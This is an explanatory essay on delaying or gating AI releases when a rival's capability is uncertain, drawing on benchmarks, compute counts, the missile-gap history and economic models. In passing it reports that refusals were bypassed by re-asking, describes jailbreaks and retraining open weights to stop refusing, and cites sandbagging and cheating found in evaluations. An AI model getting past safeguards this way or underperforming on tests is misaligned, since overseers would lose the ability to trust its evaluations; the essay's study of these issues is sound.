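# Slowing or gating rapid AI deployment when the actor's strength is unknown

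## Who is delaying whom, and what is unknown

Slowing or gating AI deployment means deliberately adding time between when a developer could build or release a system and when it does. The party that wants the delay seldom owns the system. It may be a government trying to delay a company, or one country trying to delay another, and it usually has to act on an estimate of what the other side can do. The subject is difficult largely because that estimate can be badly wrong.

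Several attempts to slow or gate AI date from 2026. In June President Donald Trump issued an order under which developers can give the US government access to their models for up to thirty days before release. Participation is voluntary, as De Mooy explains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (2026). In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the government to support tools that could "buy time" if AI began to improve itself faster than anyone could control, according to Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. On November 30 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, announced that it had delayed training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

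An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data. A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable general-purpose models of its day. The main input is computing power, or compute, which comes from specialised chips working together in data centres. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. This reliance on expensive hardware makes it easier to slow a developer down, because a state can count chips or refuse to sell them, which it can't do with ideas.

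### Defenders and actors

The defender is the party that wants to gain time, and the actor is the party it wants to slow. The terms "defender" and "actor" don't imply that either party is in the right. The actor's strength is what it can do now or soon: the abilities of its models, its computing power, and its lead over others.

The simplest pair is a regulator and a developer under its jurisdiction, such as the US government and Anthropic. The regulator is the defender, and it has a lot of legal power. In June 2026 a single government letter led Anthropic to switch off its Fable 5 model for every customer. But the regulator knows much less about the model than the company that built it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, grants that regulators often lack the knowledge they need, but still wants governments to have the power to block or reverse a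 release that fails outside testing. Until 2026 Anthropic had argued mostly for disclosure rules, reasoning that nobody yet knew what form the risks would take. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which, by the time people understand a technology's effects, it is often too late to manage them easily.

The US government has no such power over Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. It can mainly withhold things from a rival state's companies, such as advanced chips and chipmaking machines. Amodei credits export controls on these with much of the American lead, though he runs a company that profits from that lead. The government also has less information about these companies. Moonshot put its Kimi K3 model online on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the model's files by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the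 British and American governments' testing bodies, came out on July 23, which left four days to act on it before the planned release date.

A less obvious pair is software maintainers and their future attackers, who are strangers and may not have the tools yet. Developers of the Firefox browser, for example, publish a repair in the source code before the update reaches users, and a skilled reader can work out from it what was broken. According to *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

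The maintainers cannot slow these attackers themselves, but they can benefit from someone else's restraint. For instance, a developer can give maintainers a strong model before releasing it to everyone else. The head start is the time between the defenders' first access to an ability and the attackers' access to an equal one. Maintainers use it for hardening, which means finding and repairing flaws. So the party that imposes a delay can be different from the party that uses it.

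### Building, release and spread

"Slowing AI" can mean slowing the building of a model, its release, or its spread once it is out.

Anthropic delayed building a model by postponing pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Only a delay at this stage keeps the abilities themselves from existing for a while. Such a delay is hard to make complete, and UA.News notes that smaller-scale research at the company continued and will make up part of the lost time. Anthropic was slowing itself, so it knew the actor's strength about as well as anyone can. Amodei's larger aim is pacing, meaning that AI abilities advance only as fast as safety work can match. That would have to include competitors whose strength he cannot see. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* points out that it would need cooperation between rival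 companies and rival nations, and Trump had rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. The signatories of the July statement thought that a company slowing down alone would mostly let the others pass it.

A model whose release is delayed still exists and is usually in use, because developers run their strongest models internally to write code and do AI research before they sell them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) collects what Anthropic has disclosed about one such model, Claude Mythos Preview. Employees used it widely in the later stages of its own development, and the company reported an average fourfold gain in staff productivity from it.

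A gate is a rule that forbids release or some use of a model until a stated condition is met. If it covers only release, it does not restrict the developer's own use. Such a gate might keep criminals from using a model for hacking for three months, while the developer uses that model to build the next one. That may be acceptable if the worry is misuse by outsiders, but it does not address the worry that AI research will run out of control.

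AI capabilities spread as others learn to match a released model, and the time this takes is the catch-up time. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured it for hacking ability. The best freely downloadable models performed like leading commercial ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. AISI treats this gap as time for network defenders to prepare. Chip controls are partly meant to lengthen it.

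### Why a developer can recall a closed model and not an open one

A trained model is, in practice, its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Developers choose how much access to give. Bengio and colleagues describe a scale that runs from models no outsider can use, through chatbots and paid API access, to models whose weights anyone can download.

The developer of a closed model keeps control of the weights, and users send requests to the model. Every request passes through one channel, so the developer can monitor for abuse, fix a fault for everyone at once, ban a customer or turn the model off. It can also turn the model back on, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 about two weeks after the shutdown (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

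An open-weight model is a set of files on other people's machines. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that a careful developer can patch or withdraw a hazardous closed model, while open weights spread quickly and permanently. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies. Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual wrongdoers, but a determined one will find the files elsewhere.

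The same difference determines how well safeguards hold, meaning the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. An attacker using a closed model has to get past them with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make the model comply anyway. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which extract some help in particular circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. It thought people would probably find universal ones eventually. Someone who has the weights hardly needs a jailbreak, because they can retrain the model until it stops refusing and run it without the filters. Sometimes even retraining is unnecessary. The open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by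 asking again.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later, but nobody can close it again. Z.AI, which makes the open-weight GLM models, helped to write the framework. The difference matters a great deal to a defender who is unsure of the actor's strength, because if the first estimate of a closed model turns out too low, somebody can still act on the correction.

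This contrast between open-weight and closed models has limits. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and modifying these models takes so much compute and skill. Withdrawing a closed model also doesn't undo what people did with it while it was available. They still know about the software flaws it found for them and still have any outputs they saved.

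### What the defender does not know

One unknown is how capable the model is, and even a competent test can leave considerable uncertainty. In a simulated break-in of 32 steps, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. That average makes its developer, Moonshot, look well behind, but Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and a real attacker can also try ten times. The simulated network had no active defenders, which makes any model look stronger than it would be against a well-guarded target. The testers also had to base their overall score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and they gave it a wider margin of error than other models' scores.

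A model can also cause errors by performing below its real ability in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

Another unknown is how far ahead the actor is. In July, AISI estimated that closed models led open-weight ones in hacking by four to seven months, and in October Epoch AI estimated six to seven. For general ability, Epoch AI had estimated an average lead of four months in May. These differences matter in practice. Suppose a developer gives its model only to software maintainers for six months. If rivals need seven months to match it and then publish their weights, the maintainers get the full six-month head start. If rivals need four, the maintainers get only four months, and ordinary users go without the model for another two months that add nothing to the head start. All these estimates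 compare models that testers could access, so they leave out any secret model a rival may have.

It is even harder to see what the actor is doing or intends to do. Drug companies must submit trial protocols and results to the US regulator before and during testing. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that the internal use of AI models produces no comparable signal. Lawmakers have begun to ask for such a signal. California's SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the EU's code of practice asks developers to describe how they have used a model. Charnock and colleagues find that neither specifies what information about internal use developers should disclose.

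Periodic reports also create a monitoring lag, the delay between an actor changing course and others learning of it. With quarterly reports and no other source, a company that changes course the day after filing has about three months before anyone outside hears of it. No test of a model can show whether its owner plans to sell it, publish it or keep it for a military programme.

### Partial control

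The defender usually controls only one channel or can only make one input more expensive, and the actor has ways around these limits. Not knowing the actor's strength would matter less if the defender had full control over the actor, because it could stop everything, investigate, and start again.

A company can hide its best model by keeping it for internal use, or rush to release a model before a new rule takes effect. Charnock and colleagues worry that news of one company moving compute to internal work would push its competitors to speed up their own internal work.

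The actor may also avoid the restriction. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations in training, and American proposals have used 10²⁶. De Mooy notes that developers can arrange their training to stay under such a threshold, or add abilities afterwards with methods that take little compute. Another way is distillation, which means training one model to imitate the outputs of another. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology, according to The Decoder. Sometimes the defender's own rules leave a gap. The White House's voluntary review covers certain closed models and reportedly no open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If so, the review holds back only closed models, which could be recalled after release, and exempts open models,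 which can't be.

Making misuse harder is still useful, even when it doesn't prevent it. Anthropic aimed to make jailbreaks of Fable 5 narrow or very expensive, rather than impossible. Such obstacles stop people with little money, skill or patience, but may barely slow a state programme. Whether a partial measure works therefore depends on the actor's strength, which the defender is guessing.

Waiting for a better estimate of strength also carries risk. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for proof may see the harm first. Overestimating strength can keep a harmless model from maintainers who would have used it to repair their software. Underestimating it can lead to a delay that ends before the repairs are done, or to public release of the weights with no delay at all. It is therefore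 unclear what a delay achieves, and for whom, if the estimate is wrong in either direction.

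## How strength is estimated and how estimates go wrong

A defender can test the actor's models, rely on outsiders who tested them early, estimate the actor's chips and power supply, study its released products, or gather intelligence through satellites and informants. Each method measures a different part of the actor's strength, and most tend to err consistently high or consistently low. Knowing which method produced an estimate therefore helps a defender decide how long a delay needs to be.

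### Tests of the model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A model that completes a task without cheating is capable of it, but a model may also fail a task it is capable of because of a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little time. Testing therefore tends to understate what a model can do on tasks of that kind.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which draws on about fifteen hacking benchmarks, illustrates how much testers' choices vary. In AISI's simulated break-ins, most models could use up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text), while the older GPT-4o was limited to 10 million. Many of the benchmarks score a model by its average success rate on a single attempt. OpenAI's capture-the-flag tests, which are hacking puzzles with a hidden string to retrieve, count a success if any of twelve attempts works. A model that succeeds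 one time in ten would score 10% by the first measure and about 72% by OpenAI's, assuming the attempts are independent. As with Kimi K3, the higher number is the better guide to what a persistent attacker could do.

Testers look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by reading the model's reasoning, the text it writes while working through a task. METR, a non-profit, used AI to review this text when it tested GPT-5 before release. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review helped it conclude that GPT-5 was probably not sandbagging. The review also found many cases of cheating, which can raise a score. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions about the model gave METR more confidence. The check therefore depends on the developer's cooperation and on the model writing down what it is actually doing.

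Estimates can also become imprecise when a test has too few tasks that are hard for the model. METR times people on software tasks, then fits a curve to the model's success rate to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence for setting an upper limit. A defender who planned around 12 hours could have been underestimating the model by a factor of five.

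Benchmarks can overstate ability too, at least for ordinary work. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that a computer can score all of METR's tasks, that none involve other AI agents, and that few penalise mistakes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI to argue that models handle much shorter tasks at work than benchmark trends predict, and that the difference is growing. How much this matters depends on what the defender fears. A break-in is fairly similar to a benchmark task because it either works or doesn't, but running a research programme is much less similar.

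### What a test result is worth

Suppose a defender thinks, before any testing, that a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. The available test catches 70% of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. For 1,000 models like this one, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Safe | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

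Of the 780 models with a clean result, 60 (7.7%) are dangerous. Of the 220 flagged models, 140 (64%) are dangerous. If the defender held back every flagged model and no others, it would hold back 80 safe models (false alarms) and let through 60 dangerous ones (misses).

Bayes' rule gives the same answer more quickly. The odds after a test are the odds before it, multiplied by how much likelier the result is for a dangerous model than for a safe one. A clean result is a third as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one (30% against 90%), so odds of 1 to 4 that the model is dangerous become 1 to 12. A flag is seven times as likely (70% against 10%), so the same starting odds become 7 to 4.

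The defender usually has to guess the test's sensitivity. If dangerous models underperform on the test, so that it catches only 40% of them, a clean result leaves a 14% chance of danger, nearly twice the 7.7% the defender believes. The starting estimate also matters. With a prior of 50%, the original test would leave a 25% chance of danger after a clean result. A second clean result from an equally good test lowers the 7.7% to 2.7%, but only if the two tests fail for unrelated reasons. If the model recognises both as tests and underperforms each time, the second result adds almost no information.

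### Outsiders with early access

Developers who test their own models have products to sell and reputations to protect, and they can also make simple errors. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey about the company's models. Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and METR recommended a larger sample and more detailed response options.

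Outside testers don't have the same stake in the result. By May 2026 Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had all agreed to let CAISI test models before release, and CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. These agreements are voluntary. Outside testers can still underestimate a model's ability, and they can overestimate it when the test target is artificial. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on multi-step attacks, but Tom Quinn, writing for Digit, noted that the testers couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

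Early access is also least available for the actors a government knows least about. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations, and most of the reports on American models involved the developer, while none of the three on Chinese models did. Outside testers may have to wait until a foreign rival's model is public.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 as a leap in hacking ability and gave it only to selected organisations. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several benchmarks and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. In June, Epoch AI tried to settle the dispute from public evidence by combining about fifteen benchmarks into one index and comparing each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3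 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Some of the sceptics were looking at results from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 in strength. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Other comparisons used benchmarks on which both models were near the maximum achievable score. That maximum can be well below 100%, because some tasks are impossible. ExploitGym, for instance, contains 898 real software flaws, and its creators estimated that only 60–70% of them allow the kind of attack the test requires.

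The index mostly measures how well a model turns a known flaw into a working attack. Finding flaws is a separate skill, and Epoch AI had no good benchmark for it, so it counted published flaws instead. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also offering up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four false positives.

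Epoch AI concluded that the advance in building attacks was real but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The wide interval makes a delay hard to plan, since 3 months and 13 months call for different plans. A model seven months ahead of trend is not necessarily seven months ahead of its rivals, because they may be ahead of trend too, as GPT-5.5 was.

### Models that outsiders have not seen

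Released products are the easiest evidence to get, but they understate a developer's strength because they leave out newer models used inside the company. For example, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lag closed models by four months, but it only counted closed models that had been released. If a leading developer has had a better unreleased model for three months, its true lead is closer to seven months, unless open-weight developers also have better unreleased models.

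METR got an unusually close look at Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR learned of three unreleased models, whose training had ended in July, August–September and September–October. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's was higher because it included the unreleased models. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that, with public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate had not changed.

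Even with inside access, METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The score index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate progress, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic employees put their productivity gain at around 12 times, but Infobae notes that METR treated this as very weak evidence. People had answered with little effort, and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. Anyone relying on staff impressions would have overestimated the speed-up several times over.

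The public also has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. People who see the same data can still disagree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but says they might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

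In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) calculate how much a developer could gain from such a hidden period. In their model, two firms develop AI only as fast as safety work advances, and each sees the other's progress after a lag L. If full speed is 1 and safety work moves at speed g, a firm that secretly moves at full speed builds a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival notices. With a six-month lag and safety work at half speed, the lead is three months of full-speed progress.

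### Counting chips and power

Computing power is easier to observe than a secret model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that large data centres need big cooling systems, which are hard to hide. Analysts can measure the cooling equipment in satellite images, work out how much heat it can remove, and from that estimate the electricity use. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the organisation combines the images with permits and company disclosures. Epoch AI then expresses the result in H100-equivalents by dividing the chips' peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100.

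Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), updated on November 6, applies this to one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. In March, one building had cooling towers, but a crane stood over the roof and no vapour was visible, so Epoch AI did not count the building as fully operational. By May, the fans were turning and cars were parked outside, so Epoch AI counted it. In August, with three buildings running, the estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts for the computers. Epoch AI projects 141,000 H100-equivalents and 351 megawatts in early 2028.

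According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales, allowing for the delay before installation. It compared the cooling capacity of 286 megawatts, which includes a fourth building not yet in use, with a 304-megawatt substation and 230 megawatts of backup generators. These figures agree reasonably well, but they support the power estimate more than the chip count. Epoch AI also assumes that about 76% of the racks are occupied, based on a report on the surrounding district. If all were occupied, the computing power would be about a third higher.

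SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis had 1,112,000 H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts in August, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do much less work per watt and export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China. An analyst who counted only megawatts would overestimate Horinger's computing capacity by a factor of about 2.5.

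Even a perfect count of chips does not show who is using them or for what. SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2, but Anthropic uses some of them, so counting them all as SpaceXAI's would overstate its strength and understate Anthropic's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs something like a know-your-customer scheme, under which sellers identify their buyers, to learn how Chinese users get and use computing power. Without one, a count of visible sites will probably miss smaller sites and rented capacity.

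Announcements, by contrast, tend to overstate strength, because companies want to impress investors, customers and rivals, and may describe planned capacity as if it already existed. In January 2026 Elon Musk presented Colossus 2 as a one-gigawatt site. Satellite images showed about 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026), and Epoch AI did not expect the site to reach a gigawatt until May. A rival who believed Musk's claim would have overestimated the site's strength nearly threefold.

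### The missile gap

Intelligence agencies can learn things an actor tries to hide, but their evidence is often thin, and analysts fill the gaps with assumptions. The resulting estimates can be too low or too high. In September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the CIA named mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. A decade later, American agencies overestimated Soviet missile strength.

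The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik in October. That December, US intelligence agencies forecast that it would have up to ten such missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 about a year later, and 500 two or three years after the first ten. On that forecast, the United States would have far fewer for a time, which politicians called the missile gap. John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. But by 1961 the Soviet Union had only four launchers for these missiles at its base at Plesetsk, and perhaps a few test pads it could have used in a war.

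The forecast was mainly a judgement of what Soviet factories could produce if the leadership gave missiles top priority. But the R-7 missile was huge, slow to fuel and expensive to base, and the leadership chose to wait for better designs. Nikita Khrushchev hid that choice by boasting about mass production. American U-2 spy planes found no missile fields, but they had photographed only part of the country, so analysts could not rule out missiles elsewhere. President Eisenhower doubted the gap, partly because of these flights, but he could not publicly explain why without revealing them.

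Satellite photographs corrected the error. The first successful Corona mission, in August 1960, photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. As coverage grew over the following year, suspected missile sites turned out to be empty. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, also reported that the programme was small. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Air Force intelligence, whose service wanted more missiles of its own, still estimated about 50.

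By then the United States had acted on the higher numbers. In late 1957 it offered medium-range missiles to its European allies, partly to cover the expected gap. The ones it placed in Turkey later became part of the bargain that ended the Cuban missile crisis. In March 1961 Kennedy asked for ten more missile submarines and double the production capacity for the new Minuteman missile, although his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters in February that there was no gap. The build-up continued after the estimate fell, eventually reaching 1,000 Minutemen, so the false forecast was not its only cause. Many historians think that Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly because the Soviet Union was so far behind.

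## When waiting is worth its cost

Delaying an AI model helps only if it lowers the harm from the model or brings information that could change what the defender does. President Kennedy faced a similar decision in early 1961, when he requested more American missiles. Waiting for a better estimate of Soviet missiles would have been worthwhile only if a lower number would have changed his request.

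### A break-even rule

Suppose a model has a chance p of being dangerous, and releasing a dangerous model now would do harm H. The expected harm of releasing now is p × H. If the defender waits T months, hardening removes a share r of that harm, so waiting reduces expected harm by p × r × H. Waiting also deprives the public of benefits worth b a month, or b × T in total.

A rival may also release an equal model before maintainers finish the repairs. Attackers then get the ability anyway, and the simplest assumption is that the wait has gained nothing. If the chance of this is q, the defender should wait when

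(1 − q) × p × r × H > b × T

Suppose p = 5%, H = 1,000, r = 0.6, b = 10 and T = 2, with H and b in the same units, such as millions of dollars. With no rival, the gain from waiting is 30 and the cost is 20, so the defender should wait. If q = 0.5, the gain falls to 15, so the defender should release at once. The gain equals the cost when q is one third.

Misjudging strength can bias this decision in either direction. A defender who underestimates the model sets p or H too low and releases too early, while one who underestimates the model's rivals sets q too low and may delay release without any benefit.

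When strength is uncertain, the defender should average over the possibilities instead of using only the most likely one. Suppose a dangerous model would probably do harm of 200, but there is a 20% chance that it is much stronger than it looks and would do 4,200. The average harm is 1,000, so the gain from waiting is still 30. A defender who used only the more likely figure would calculate a gain of 6 and release the model. With averaging, however, a tiny chance of enormous harm can justify almost any delay, so the result is only as reliable as the evidence for the 20%.

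The rule applies to a wait of fixed length, but hardening usually slows down as maintainers finish the easy repairs. Suppose each month removes the same fraction of the remaining harm, and two months together remove 60%. Waiting then gains 18.4 in the first month, 11.6 in the second and 7.4 in the third, while each month costs 10. The defender should stop waiting after two months, although waiting three months would still be better than not waiting at all.

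The rule also leaves out some things that matter in practice. The chance q grows with the length of the wait, although repairs that maintainers finish before the rival's release still protect people. Some benefits are only postponed, so b × T is too high. The people who lose the benefits are often not those who would suffer the harm. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that rivals who watch each other may respond to a delay with one of their own, so q is not fixed.

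### Keeping an irreversible choice open

Waiting can be worthwhile even when nobody repairs anything, if the release is irreversible and the defender expects to learn something. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument about land in 1974. People can build on a wild area later, but they can't easily restore it once they have built. If they may learn more about what the area is worth, they give up the chance to use that knowledge by building now, which is a loss even for someone who is indifferent to risk.

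Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar idea for business investment. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) summarises their idea that enough uncertainty gives a firm reason to put off an irreversible investment until the uncertainty resolves. The investment has to look profitable today and also beat the value of deciding later.

Suppose a model is worth 10 a month and will be useful for ten months before something better replaces it. As before, it has a 5% chance of being dangerous and doing harm of 1,000, so releasing it now is worth 100 − 50 = 50. If two months of testing would show for certain whether it is dangerous, the defender could wait and release it only if it is safe. Waiting is then worth 95% of the remaining 80, or 76, so the information alone justifies the delay.

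A less reliable test makes the case for waiting much weaker. If the test catches 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, waiting is worth about 55, barely more than releasing now. If the chance that the model is dangerous were 2% instead of 5%, releasing now would be worth 80 and waiting for this test only 65.

Whether a release can be reversed matters as much as the quality of the test. Suppose the model is closed, two months of use would reveal any danger, and withdrawing it then would limit the harm to 200. Releasing it now is worth 86, which is more than waiting is worth, even for the perfect test. For an open-weight model with the same abilities, releasing now is still worth 50 and waiting 76, so the defender should wait. The same estimate of strength can therefore justify delaying an open model and releasing a closed one.

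The defender must also be able to act on what it learns. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which applies these ideas to companies adopting AI, notes that an option requires a credible right to choose later, a limit on what one can lose, and a real decision at the end. A government gains nothing from testing a model if it would approve the model whatever the results, or if it loses the choice because a rival releases the same ability first. Tan also notes that the prospect of coming second makes waiting less valuable to a competitor.

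### Gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman extend the argument from a single choice to a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Some of the sectors that switched then can't switch back, and they suffer damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become. As long as there is no disaster, people grow more confident that there won't be one.

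A sector should switch to AI once the yearly gain exceeds the expected loss. That loss is the chance of a disaster that year, times the chance that the sector can't switch back, times the value of everything it would lose from then on. Because the chance of a disaster shrinks over time and the gain grows, every sector switches eventually, starting with those that have the least to lose.

In their numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive if one is coming. Half of the sectors using the new technology can't switch back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's gross output. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one grows by 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60. The estimated chance of a disaster falls slowly, to about 8% after 20 years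 without one and about 3% after 40.

A better technology can warrant slower adoption, partly because the damage grows with the technology's abilities and partly because a short delay matters little when decades of fast growth follow it. But much of the difference comes from the 4% discount rate. At that rate, a permanent loss that grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of about 71 times its first-year size, and one that grows by 3.8% about 500 times. The 60-year figure therefore depends heavily on the choice of a growth rate just below the discount rate, and Acemoglu and Lensman warn that the true parameters are very uncertain. When the damage is smaller than the technology's output, their result reverses and faster growth favours faster adoption.

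In this model, unregulated firms adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A single tax on all sectors can slow adoption but can't change the order. Temporarily barring the most dangerous sectors from using AI can change it, while letting the others go ahead. But this requires control over each use. A regulator could keep power companies from using a model for some years, but it couldn't stop criminals who have downloaded the model's weights.

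### When the developer knows more than the regulator

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, everyone sees the same evidence. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) instead assume that the developer learns privately whether its technology is safe. At any given level of confidence, the developer wants to go at least as far as the regulator does. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, how quickly, or whether it will learn anything. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy with the best worst-case result.

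The resulting policy has a fixed fee for taking part, no further charge as development proceeds, and a hard limit. Below the limit, nothing distorts the developer's decision to stop after bad news. Since the developer is more eager to continue than the regulator, the regulator would also want to stop at that point.

The hard limit is for the opposite case, which Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose the developer will continue as long as it is 60% confident that the technology is safe, but the regulator would want 90%. Months pass without an accident, and the developer continues because its confidence stays between the two. A tax proportional to development may not stop it, and in the worst case the regulator's losses are unbounded. This is plausible when harms are rare and extreme, because the absence of a disaster is then weak evidence of safety.

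The regulator can raise or lower the limit as it learns, but only in response to its own beliefs. If the limit rose whenever the developer expressed confidence, it would no longer protect against weak optimism. The regulator therefore needs its own experts and tests.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar policy with a different argument. In their model, taxes meant to make developers pay for the harm they cause don't work properly, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each one believes. The regulator does better by choosing between immediate release and a restricted trial, then using any trial results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

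Slowing or gating deployment suits a defender who is unsure of the actor's strength, because it doesn't rely on the actor's own account of that strength. But it assumes that the defender can enforce a limit. The US government can enforce one on Anthropic but not on Moonshot.

### When harms appear only in use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about harms at the same rate whether or not they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that the value of waiting depends on this assumption. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance that anyone notices in the first period equals the rate of adoption. With no adoption, nobody learns anything, so a delay only postpones the same uncertain decision.

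Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if it is harmful, damage of 4. Without any learning, adopting it is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 25%. Now suppose that full adoption reveals any harm after one period, that people can then stop, and that the second period counts for 0.9 of the first. Adoption becomes worthwhile up to a chance of about 39%. People accept an expected loss in the first period because they can continue if the technology proves safe. (Gans's January 2024 draft prints a formula that would give 61%, apparently because of a sign error. His own payoffs give 39%.)

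Gans then compares learning from use with learning in a laboratory, where people can discover harms without adopting the technology. The table shows how the chance to learn changes the best level of early adoption. An optimist is someone who already expects the benefits to exceed the damage.

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
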